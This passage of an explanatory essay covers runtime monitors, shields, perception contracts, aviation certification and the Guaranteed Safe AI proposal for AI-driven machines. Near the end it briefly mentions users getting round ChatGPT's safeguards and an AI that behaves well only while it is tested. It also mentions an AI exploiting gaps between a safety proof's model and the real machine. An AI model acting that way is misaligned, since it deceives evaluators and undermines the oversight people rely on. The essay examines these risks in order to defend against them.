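The standard design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A high-performance controller normally drives the machine, a verified backup controller can keep it safe, though perhaps with worse performance, and a decision module switches between them. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) applies this design to a controller trained by trial and error. The backup does not have to do the same job as the main controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical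 Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes for robots whose controllers include large pretrained models. Such a robot might follow spoken instructions, while its backup can only stop it.

The decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but certainly will. They define the safe set as the states from which the machine can avoid danger forever. For the braking car, a formula describes this set. For more complicated machines, a computer can simulate the backup from the current state and check that the path stays clear and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a car at rest or an aircraft flying in a circle.

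The F-16 fighter has a system that works this way, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was a person, but the design would be the same for a neural network.

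Auto GCAS has a single manoeuvre, a roll to level followed by a 5g pull-up. It continually predicts the manoeuvre's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off. An overly cautious monitor may therefore be proven safe but offer no protection because pilots have switched it off.

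In the original Simplex design, once the backup takes over, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to the neural network and to retrain it after it proposes an unsafe action. The method was applied to a rover crossing an obstacle field and to an artificial pancreas. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify the backup in advance. Its system checks each backup plan as the machine runs and keeps the last one that passed. With these checks, groups of simulated F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

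### Shields and barrier functions

A shield blocks individual actions instead of handing the whole machine to a backup. Suppose a learned policy controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. The open valve adds up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least 3 seconds. Because opening it may add 6 litres, the shield blocks this when the tank holds more than 94. It also closes an open valve when less than 2 litres of room remains. The shield allows all other actions.

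Engineers can also use a shield during training, so that a robot can learn by trial and error without wrecking itself. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with penalising unsafe actions in the reward, which discourages those actions but doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid them. However, a policy trained only with a shield may not learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks, so it could be dangerous without one.

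For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. If h cannot fall when it is zero, a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. A proof of this for a particular controller is called a barrier certificate. A control barrier function also shows which actions are allowed at each moment.

If we ignore the half-second delay in the braking example, we can use h = d − v²/10, where d is the gap in metres. The gap shrinks at rate v, and an acceleration a changes v²/10 at rate va/5, so

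dh/dt = −v − va/5.

Suppose we require that h never falls faster than 0.5h per second. When h reaches zero, it can then fall no further. Rearranging gives a limit on the acceleration, a ≤ 2.5h/v − 5. At 20 m/s the limits are:

| Gap (m) | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | −2.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −5 |

A Simplex monitor would do nothing until the gap fell to 40 metres and then brake as hard as possible. The barrier function slows the car gradually and never requires more braking than the car can produce.

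*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes such a filter for laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. When the AI's command would break a limit, such as a chemical reactor's temperature limit, the filter replaces it with the closest command that would not. The guarantee assumes that the filter measures and corrects the equipment continuously, but laboratory equipment receives separate commands and takes time to execute them. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a procedure that simulates and checks each operation before it starts.

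The Lyapunov functions that Harper favoured also provide safe sets, because the machine cannot leave the region where such a function is below a given value. Finding such a function is often very hard, and Jun Liu's group at the University of Waterloo has trained neural networks to do it. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New AI systems are teaching machines to verifiably function safely*, the network produces a candidate function, and an SMT solver checks that it is positive everywhere except at the goal and that it always falls. Close to the goal, where the function and its rate of decrease are both nearly zero and a small error could invalidate the proof, the method uses a simpler function. The group handled systems with up to 20 interacting parts by verifying small parts separately and combining the results.

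As with proofs written by AI, nobody has to trust the network, because the solver checks the function. But the check relies on equations for the machine's motion, and those equations are an assumption, like the braking rate on a dry road.

### Perception contracts

All these methods need to know the state of the machine, at least to within a stated error. For a car that finds its lane with a camera, that error depends on a neural network. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has developed "perception contracts" to deal with this. For each true state of the machine, a contract gives a set of estimates that the perception system may return. It has to meet two conditions:

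- **Correctness.** If every estimate is in its set, the machine stays safe.
- **Conformance.** The real perception system's estimates are in their sets.

Engineers can prove correctness, because it involves only the controller, the physics and the contract, but they have to test conformance. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares this approach to driving with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading at least 5 below the limit will never speed. The approach avoids having to define a lane or a runway in pixels, because the contract only limits how far an estimate may be from the truth.

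Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, applied an early version to lane keeping in a simulated electric car. A network called LaneNet found the lane markings, and other software used them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its heading angle. The researchers divided positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and angles up to 15 degrees into as many as 160 cells. In each cell they fitted a formula to the system's typical estimates. They then calculated how far an estimate could be from the formula's value before the controller might steer the car further off course. They used CBMC, a model checker for C programs, to verify the controller's code with the contract in place of the camera and network.

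The conformance tests used at least 300 images per cell, from roads with two, four or six lanes in daylight and at dawn. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of the real estimates met the contract. With 300 images, there is a 90% chance that the true rate is no more than 6.2 percentage points below the measured one.

However, almost no estimates met the contract near the centre of the lane, where the car was safest. The contract required that the car's error never increase, and when the error is already zero, almost any mistake in the estimate will increase it. A weaker contract, which required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, removed the gap at the centre but still failed in some cells where the car was far from the centre and pointing outward.

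### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, studied the harder problem of landing an aircraft. Their simulated aircraft started about 2,300 metres from the touchdown point and 120 metres up, and descended at 3 degrees. A network picked out known points on the runway in the camera image, and other software calculated the aircraft's position from them. To be safe, the aircraft had to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes that led down to the runway.

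The researchers wanted to know which lighting conditions were safe for the landing. Their algorithm learned a contract from about 40,000 samples and calculated every path the aircraft could take if the contract held. When some paths left the boxes, the algorithm removed the lighting conditions with the worst estimates, divided the starting positions into smaller groups, and tried again. After 12 rounds it had a proof for the remaining conditions. The removed conditions included some with normal background light but a low sun, whose glare made the runway too bright for the network. For another group of starting positions, the algorithm found conditions in which the landing failed.

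Li and colleagues used the same method for a drone that flew through a series of gates, with varying fog and light. They then ran simulations with the real perception software:

| Task | Conditions | Simulations | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | Covered by the proof | 30 | 30 |
| Landing | Removed by the algorithm | 10 | 2 |
| Drone racing | Covered by the proof | 20 | 20 |
| Drone racing | Outside those covered by the proof | 20 | 1 |

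The method was therefore good at separating safe conditions from dangerous ones. But the proof assumes that every estimate meets the contract, and only 92.4% did in the landing samples and 72.4% for the drone. During the 30 simulated landings 98.6% did, which still left about 14 estimates per landing that broke the contract. The aircraft landed safely every time, probably because later estimates corrected the occasional bad one before it did much harm. The theorem does not cover this kind of recovery, so the evidence for safety in these landings came from the simulations, and 30 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

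The conformance figures also apply only to conditions like those in the samples. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the figures as the probability that the car is safe, and Li and colleagues list changes in conditions after deployment as a limitation of their method. By 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees on a drone that landed on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aeroplane.

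### Correcting the estimates during operation

A contract limits what the estimate can be for a given true state, but a moving car has only the estimate. To use the contract on the road, engineers have to reverse it by working out which true states could have produced a given estimate. In the braking example, a reading of 60 metres means the true gap is between 55 and 65 metres, and the monitor should act as if the gap were 55 metres.

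Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, used this idea to land a real quadcopter safely on a pad, a task that had failed without the contract. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tried it on a simulated car following another vehicle in varied weather. They collected 45 scenarios in which perception errors had made the car unsafe. When the controller acted on the most dangerous state consistent with each estimate, 33 of the 45 became safe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average.

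The failures in the remaining 12 scenarios show that safety depends on the reversed contract, which a second neural network had learned from data. Miao and colleagues attribute these failures to cases where the true state was outside the set that this network produced. Other methods have the same weakness. *VISION-SLS* (2026) reports 100% safety on a test problem with a small racing car, compared with 93% for an earlier method, but its guarantee holds only if the bound on the sensing error is valid.

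### Shared sensors and missing fallbacks

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guarding AI with simpler components, but they acknowledge that in many systems the guard also needs AI to perceive its surroundings. Auto GCAS avoids this because the ground does not move and is already mapped, but no map shows where pedestrians are. If a monitor relies on the same camera and network as the controller, and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor will judge the road clear even if its own calculations are correct. *Science of Safe AI* notes more generally that the lack of "ground truth" while a system is running limits monitoring.

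One reply is to give the monitor different sensors, such as radar, or a different network. The benefit depends on how often the monitor and the system it checks fail at the same time. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if all the misses happen in fog, and 1% of obstacles appear in fog, each sensor misses 10% of the obstacles there. Even if the failures are otherwise independent, both sensors miss 1% of the obstacles in fog, or one in 10,000 overall, which is 100 times the rate for fully independent failures.

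Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend several layers of defence, in which simpler or different systems guard any guard that uses AI. They propose dividing a machine's operating conditions into many small domains, so that engineers can make a narrower claim about perception in each. These measures reduce the trust that any one network needs, but engineers must still measure how often the networks fail and how often they fail together.

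The other difficulty is that a safe fallback may not exist. A car can usually stop, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a rear-end collision. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, though it can circle if it has enough fuel and space. An interlock can also block an action the machine needs, as the conditions on the A320's spoilers and thrust reversers did at Warsaw.

Designers can give a machine several fallbacks. A related system that prevents collisions between aircraft considers nine escape manoeuvres, and such systems commonly wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then use it. Designers can also limit what the machine does in normal operation so that a fallback always remains. If fog lets a car detect obstacles only when its sensor reads 30 metres or less, and the reading may be 5 metres too high, the car must be able to stop within 25 metres, which by the formula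 above limits its speed to about 13.5 m/s. This limit keeps braking available as a fallback, but the car must be able to tell how far it can see.

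## The evidence that safety regulators ask for

A runtime monitor keeps a machine safe only while the machine's sensors and brakes behave as the proof assumes. Before the machine may carry passengers, its developer has to persuade a regulator that those assumptions will fail rarely enough. In civil aviation, a failure condition that would prevent an airliner from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

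### One failure in a billion hours

The number comes from a short calculation in advisory material by Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, which Harper summarised in 2000. Large aircraft had about one fatal accident in every million flying hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. If a new design is to be no worse, all its systems together may cause one fatal accident in ten million hours. The authorities assumed that a design has about a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

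(10⁻⁶ × 1/10) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) estimates that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a failure at this rate has about a 10% chance of happening at least once. If a hundred failure conditions each occurred at the maximum permitted rate, the fleet could expect about ten accidents, so the target is less extreme than it sounds.

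Harper objected that the calculation assumes a human pilot. It leaves out the other nine-tenths of accidents, which came from human error, bad weather and other causes. That made sense when an aircraft's systems only carried the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and the pilot dealt with the outside world. But a system that issues commands itself can make mistakes that previously only a pilot or an air traffic controller could make. Harper noted that existing automatic flight systems already did this.

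The Boeing 737 MAX later showed how much can depend on this assumption. A program called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing did not classify this failure as catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In 2018 and 2019 two aircraft crashed after MCAS acted on false readings, killing 346 people.

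Current rules do not fully answer Harper. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still includes the same calculation in its advisory material, and its proposed rules for AI cover only systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) states that AI must not lower the level of safety that people expect in aviation, but that requirement doesn't settle how to divide the risk when a machine takes over the pilot's job.

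Driverless cars have no agreed safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby note that American roads have a little over ten deaths per billion miles, which at 30 miles per hour is about one death every three million hours of driving. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought even a tenfold improvement would be far from enough, because driverless cars would still kill 320 people a year in Germany, which he considered a disaster. If the public wants these cars to be 100 to 1,000 times safer than human drivers, the target is one death in roughly 300 million to 3 billion hours, which is close to aviation's target.

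### Why testing cannot reach the target

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that λ is below one in a billion, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it. This means

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ = 3 billion hours,

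or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years, and a single failure would make the test longer.

Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure for a whole ten-hour flight, which is ten times as strict. Even testing 10,000 copies at once, it would take about 114 years on average to see the first failure.

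They also considered whether testers could run the software faster than real time. This would work for a system that makes one decision a day if each test took a tenth of a second, because the expected test time would then be about 16 months. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

Faster computers now let developers simulate far more hours of operation, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper. But they pointed out that people then have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is right. For a system that relies on a camera, people also have to trust that simulated fog affects the network as real fog would.

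Another possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less.

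Littlewood and Strigini also gave a simple formula for testers who know nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand.

### How earlier evidence shortens the test

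People usually know more than this about a system, but a developer's good record adds less than one might hope. If a method has produced n good systems in n attempts, and nobody knows anything else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next system will be good at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of missing the target.

A proof can be much stronger evidence because it can rule out whole classes of fault. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof may contain errors and applies only to a model. Bridge builders allow for errors in their models by making a bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no clear equivalent of that extra strength. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no proof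 had done so yet.

In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Fonseca and colleagues made one of the few attempts to look for such failures, and found 16 bugs in three verified systems.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how confidence from proofs and design reviews can reduce testing. Suppose a regulator is 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, and the system then runs for n hours without failing. In the worst case, the other 5% is the probability of a fault that is rare enough to stay hidden for n hours but frequent enough to cause trouble soon afterwards. If the fault's rate is λ, and x stands for e^(−λn), the chance of another 10n hours without failure is

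(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹)/(0.95 + 0.05x).

The lowest value of this formula is 96%, when x is about 0.78. For testers who know nothing else, the chance of another 10n hours without failure is only 1/11, or 9%.

Developers can also introduce a system gradually. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and each year of safe operation then supports a larger fleet. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car-safety researcher Philip Koopman criticises this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when developers start with well-founded confidence. The earliest users still face a higher risk. The reasoning also depends on the future resembling the past, so a software update or a new environment may invalidate it.

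If a fault appears, the developer can repair it. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* models a fleet whose operators report and fix faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he found that this greatly improves safety in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be. This is a particular concern for neural networks, because retraining one to correct a mistake can change its behaviour elsewhere.

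The calculation helps little with a network that is known to make mistakes. A pedestrian detector that misses someone in every large test certainly has faults, so the 0.95 in the formula becomes 0 and the other 5% becomes 100%. The result can then be as low as zero, which guarantees nothing. The calculation is more useful for a simple monitor that guards the network, since engineers can reasonably become confident that the monitor's code has no faults.

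### What DO-178C and DO-333 credit a proof with

Aviation authorities ask software developers to follow a disciplined process, described since 2011 in the standard DO-178C, rather than demonstrate a failure rate. Software whose failure could be catastrophic belongs to Level A and must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects. The standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates from facts about a program's development because, as quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods did not give "results in which confidence can be placed".

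Littlewood and Strigini had argued that the previous version, DO-178B, required a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted other evidence that was not sufficient. Some engineers concluded instead that the standard was right not to demand an impossible demonstration. The good safety record of airliners is evidence for the process as a whole, but it doesn't show which parts are responsible.

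Under DO-178C, developers refine the software requirements in stages until they are detailed enough to turn into code. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. They base their tests on the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. At Level A, the tests must also show that every condition in a decision can affect the result on its own. For the rule "brake if a and b are both true", this takes three tests: one with both true, one with only a true, and one with only b true.

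DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets developers replace some of these reviews and tests with proofs. For example, they can prove that the detailed requirements agree with the more general ones, or that the code meets its detailed requirements. The method must be sound, its notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify the assumptions. Measuring test coverage makes little sense where proofs replace tests, so developers must show in other ways that the requirements are complete and that the code does nothing unintended. They still have to run some tests on the real computer.

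Airbus had already used proofs in place of some low-level tests for the A380's software. But a proof counts only toward particular objectives, and DO-333 provides no way to convert it into a failure rate. In *Design for Validation*, Sally Johnson and Ricky Butler of NASA write that formal verification is manageable only if engineers design the system with it in mind.

### Why tracing fails for a trained network

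A trained network can pass the coverage test without giving much reason to trust it. Its code is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds, and a single input may run nearly all of it. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no engineer chose any of them to satisfy a particular requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is the industry's own analysis of why it cannot rely on existing standards for AI.

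Bloomfield and Rushby describe three things that developers have to show under a newer American approach to certification. Each is harder for a network that interprets images:

| Task | Written software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent:** the specification agrees with the requirement | Engineers review the specification or prove that it implies the requirement | Nobody has an exact specification of, say, a runway in an image |
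| **Correctness:** the implementation agrees with the specification | Engineers trace, test or prove the code | Engineers test sample images and can prove properties of small regions around them |
| **Innocuity:** anything not derived from the requirements does no harm | Engineers find the extra code and examine it | Nobody can say which weights are extra |

These difficulties are smaller when a network has an exact standard to meet, such as the table that the ACAS Xu networks were trained to imitate. Much of the problem is therefore the lack of a specification, which would remain even if a programmer wrote the pedestrian detector by hand.

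EASA's guidance replaces some of the tracing with what it calls learning assurance. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represents them. They must also control how people select and label the data, and check how well the trained model handles new examples. These requirements are sensible, but they bring back the testing problem. To be 95% confident that a network misses fewer than one runway in a million, engineers need about three million independent images without a miss, and the result applies only to the same range of conditions as the test images.

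### Rules for learned components

By late 2026, regulators had made progress on rules for learned components, but the main aviation documents were still unfinished. EASA divides AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI works with a person and may act automatically under supervision. Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, which cover the first two of these levels. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had published neither its responses nor the second proposal.

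EASA also released a draft of its third guidance paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, including operations with no person present, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). Harper's objection matters most in these cases, but the paper is guidance and not yet a regulation.

One of EASA's principles is that a tool may not need formal approval if people fully and independently verify its output. This seems to cover an AI system that writes proofs for a trusted proof checker, though somebody would still have to check the specification.

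The aerospace standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their planned standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would guide developers in building machine-learning systems and getting them certified. In August 2025, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish an analysis in June 2027 of how the standard applies to reinforcement learning.

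Road vehicles already have a document covering AI, ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024. It extends the existing car-safety standards to AI and covers training data, testing, safety analysis and monitoring on the road. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO normally reviews within three years and must eventually replace or withdraw. Developers have to derive safety requirements for their own vehicle and present an argument that the AI meets them, since the document does not set one accuracy figure for every system.

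### Assurance cases

Such an argument is called an assurance case. It starts with a main claim, such as "this car is safe enough to drive on these roads", and divides it into smaller claims until each has direct evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the case must also explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

The car with a runtime monitor from the previous section shows where a proof fits. Its developer might claim that the car will stop before it hits a stationary obstacle, and support this with four smaller claims:

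| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| If the sensor and brakes meet their limits, the braking rule stops the car in time | Mathematical proof | 0.1% |
| The monitor's program follows the rule | Proof about the code, and tests on the car's computer | 0.4% |
| The sensor detects every obstacle and measures the gap to within 5 metres | Road tests | 3% |
| The brakes slow the car by at least 5 m/s every second | Brake tests and weather records | 1% |

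The percentages are invented, and each is the probability that the claim is false. The main claim can fail only if at least one of these four does, so the probability that it is false is at most 0.1 + 0.4 + 3 + 1 = 4.5%. Even a perfect proof of the first two claims would reduce this limit only to 4%. Better evidence about the sensor would make much more difference. Writing the case this way shows where more work is worth doing, although in practice the numbers are often little better than informed guesses.

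An assurance case also exposes the domain assumptions, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider among the most difficult and error-prone parts of engineering a system. Harper thought such statements about the world needed a natural science. An assurance case requires developers to say what theory or measurements they have instead.

Bloomfield and Rushby call their version Assurance 2.0. It requires a case that is "indefeasible", meaning that no doubt remains that could reasonably change the decision. The case's arguments should rest on established theories, such as the statistics behind a test, and critics should test the case by arguing against it. This is a high standard for a learned component. For example, a developer who claims that a camera system will work in fog needs a good reason to think that the foggy test images represent the fog the system will encounter.

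### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and may overlook evidence to the contrary. She preferred hazard analysis, in which engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

A military accident supports this objection. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for about 30 years.

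Bloomfield and Rushby's approach responds by making criticism part of the case. Reviewers attach specific objections, called defeaters, to the claims they dispute. A defeater for the sensor claim above might be that every road test took place in daylight. The developer then has to provide evidence from night driving, restrict the car to daytime, or openly accept the remaining risk. Bias can affect any other form of certification too, but a written argument at least gives outsiders specific claims to challenge.

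This helps only if the critics are independent and do the work. Haddon-Cave found that the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case had failed to check it properly. Even careful people make overconfident claims. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, considers why expensive analyses predicting that accidents will be extremely rare so often turn out to be wrong, and stresses that he is not blaming wickedness.

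A proof protects against bias in one part of a safety case, because a proof checker rejects invalid steps however much the author wants to believe them. But people still choose which property to prove and which assumptions to make. A developer who is confident in a sensor may prove many properties of the brakes without ever checking the assumption that the sensor works.

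## The proposal to guarantee the safety of general AI systems

An assurance case for a car's braking monitor covers a single system with a narrow task. Some researchers want similarly strong evidence for AI systems that can write software, plan experiments and answer questions about almost anything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for producing this evidence. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's most prominent researchers, are among the co-authors.

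They argue that tests alone cannot provide this evidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only until the test ends. The group compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

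### World model, safety specification and verifier

The framework adds three components to an AI system:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **Safety specification.** A mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** Software that proves that the AI meets the safety specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

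Suppose an AI system plans the output of a country's power stations. The world model describes how the grid responds to changes in supply and demand. The safety specification requires the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. The verifier checks each plan before anyone carries it out and rejects any it cannot prove safe. The proof covers the plan rather than the planner, so the planner can be a large neural network that nobody understands and no current tool can verify.

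The "safety specification" describes effects in the world, so in Jackson's scheme it corresponds to R, the requirement. The world model corresponds to E, the domain assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For the world model, the levels are:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay implicit in the training data |
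| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, which people test against known scientific models |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the proof covers every possible world |

Level 5 suits properties of the output alone, for example that a rota never gives one nurse two shifts at once. For the safety specification, the levels are:

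| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Human judges evaluate the system |
| 2 | Ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks define some human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes in parts, all of which people audit |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
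| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every situation |

The verifier has eleven levels, some of which differ only in detail:

| Level | Verifier |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Tests, which may be improvised, standardised or partly random |
| 4–5 | An automated search for failures, which at level 5 also uses the system's internal states |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
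| 8 | A search with a known limit on how much remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The group wants level 8 or above for strong guarantees. It considers level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the proof checker. But a level 9 verifier that relies on a level 1 world model proves only that an opaque simulator predicts no harm.

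People are particularly hard to represent in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the AI's plan to be safe in every case. For a driverless car, the model might allow for a pedestrian moving in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The car would sometimes slow down unnecessarily, but the model would not have to predict anyone's intentions.

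### The argument that only proof is enough

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, had already made a stronger claim. They called proof the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Their argument has four steps:

1. If a system has no proof of safety, there is some way to make it do harm.
2. A sufficiently capable adversary may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
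3. AI will make proofs cheap to find, and they are already cheap to check.
4. People should therefore build AI, and the infrastructure around it, from systems that provably meet their specifications.

The claim about missing proofs relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in everything the axioms could describe. Tegmark and Omohundro add that every computer has a finite number of states. Their reasoning is correct for a fully described computer, because a program could in principle check every state and would either find a violation or complete a proof, though the proof might be far too long to write down.

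In the physical world, a system may be safe even when its safety can't be proved, because the axioms leave many things open. If they don't include the strength of a car's brakes, for example, no proof can show that the car will stop in time, even if the brakes are perfectly good.

There is good evidence that AI can find flaws in software. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a British government agency's call for research proposals, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Another Anthropic model found a flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. But people also rely on defences that nobody has proved secure. Signal's encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which even the recent proof about Signal assumes.

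The prediction that proofs would become easy to produce has held up best. Tegmark and Omohundro note that a complete proof checker for ordinary mathematics can be as short as 300 lines of Python. Finding a proof is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but dividing the proof into parts greatly reduces that number. If each symbol has two possibilities, a proof of 40 symbols has about a trillion candidates, while two separate parts of 20 symbols have only about two million between them. In 2023, the evidence for the prediction was that AI could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one collection. AI agents have since written proofs about real software that run to millions of lines.

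Tegmark and Omohundro's plan also requires replacing most neural networks. The networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would extract these as ordinary code. Each program would carry a proof that it met its specification, an idea George Necula developed in the 1990s. Secure hardware would run only programs with such a proof. DNA synthesisers, drones and chip factories would have similar checks, so a terrorist group with a design for a virus would face an obstacle at every stage.

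They expected the extracted code to perform as well as the networks. Researchers have recovered algorithms from parts of networks, but the most capable AI systems are still neural networks, and nobody has turned a whole one into readable code that performs as well.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that an AI system, however intelligent, "can't do what's provably impossible". This is true if the proof describes the real system. An AI cannot make a theorem false, but it can look for ways the real machine differs from the one in the theorem. The Meltdown attack exploited one such difference, the timing of operations, which the proofs about seL4 did not model.

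### How much depends on the world model

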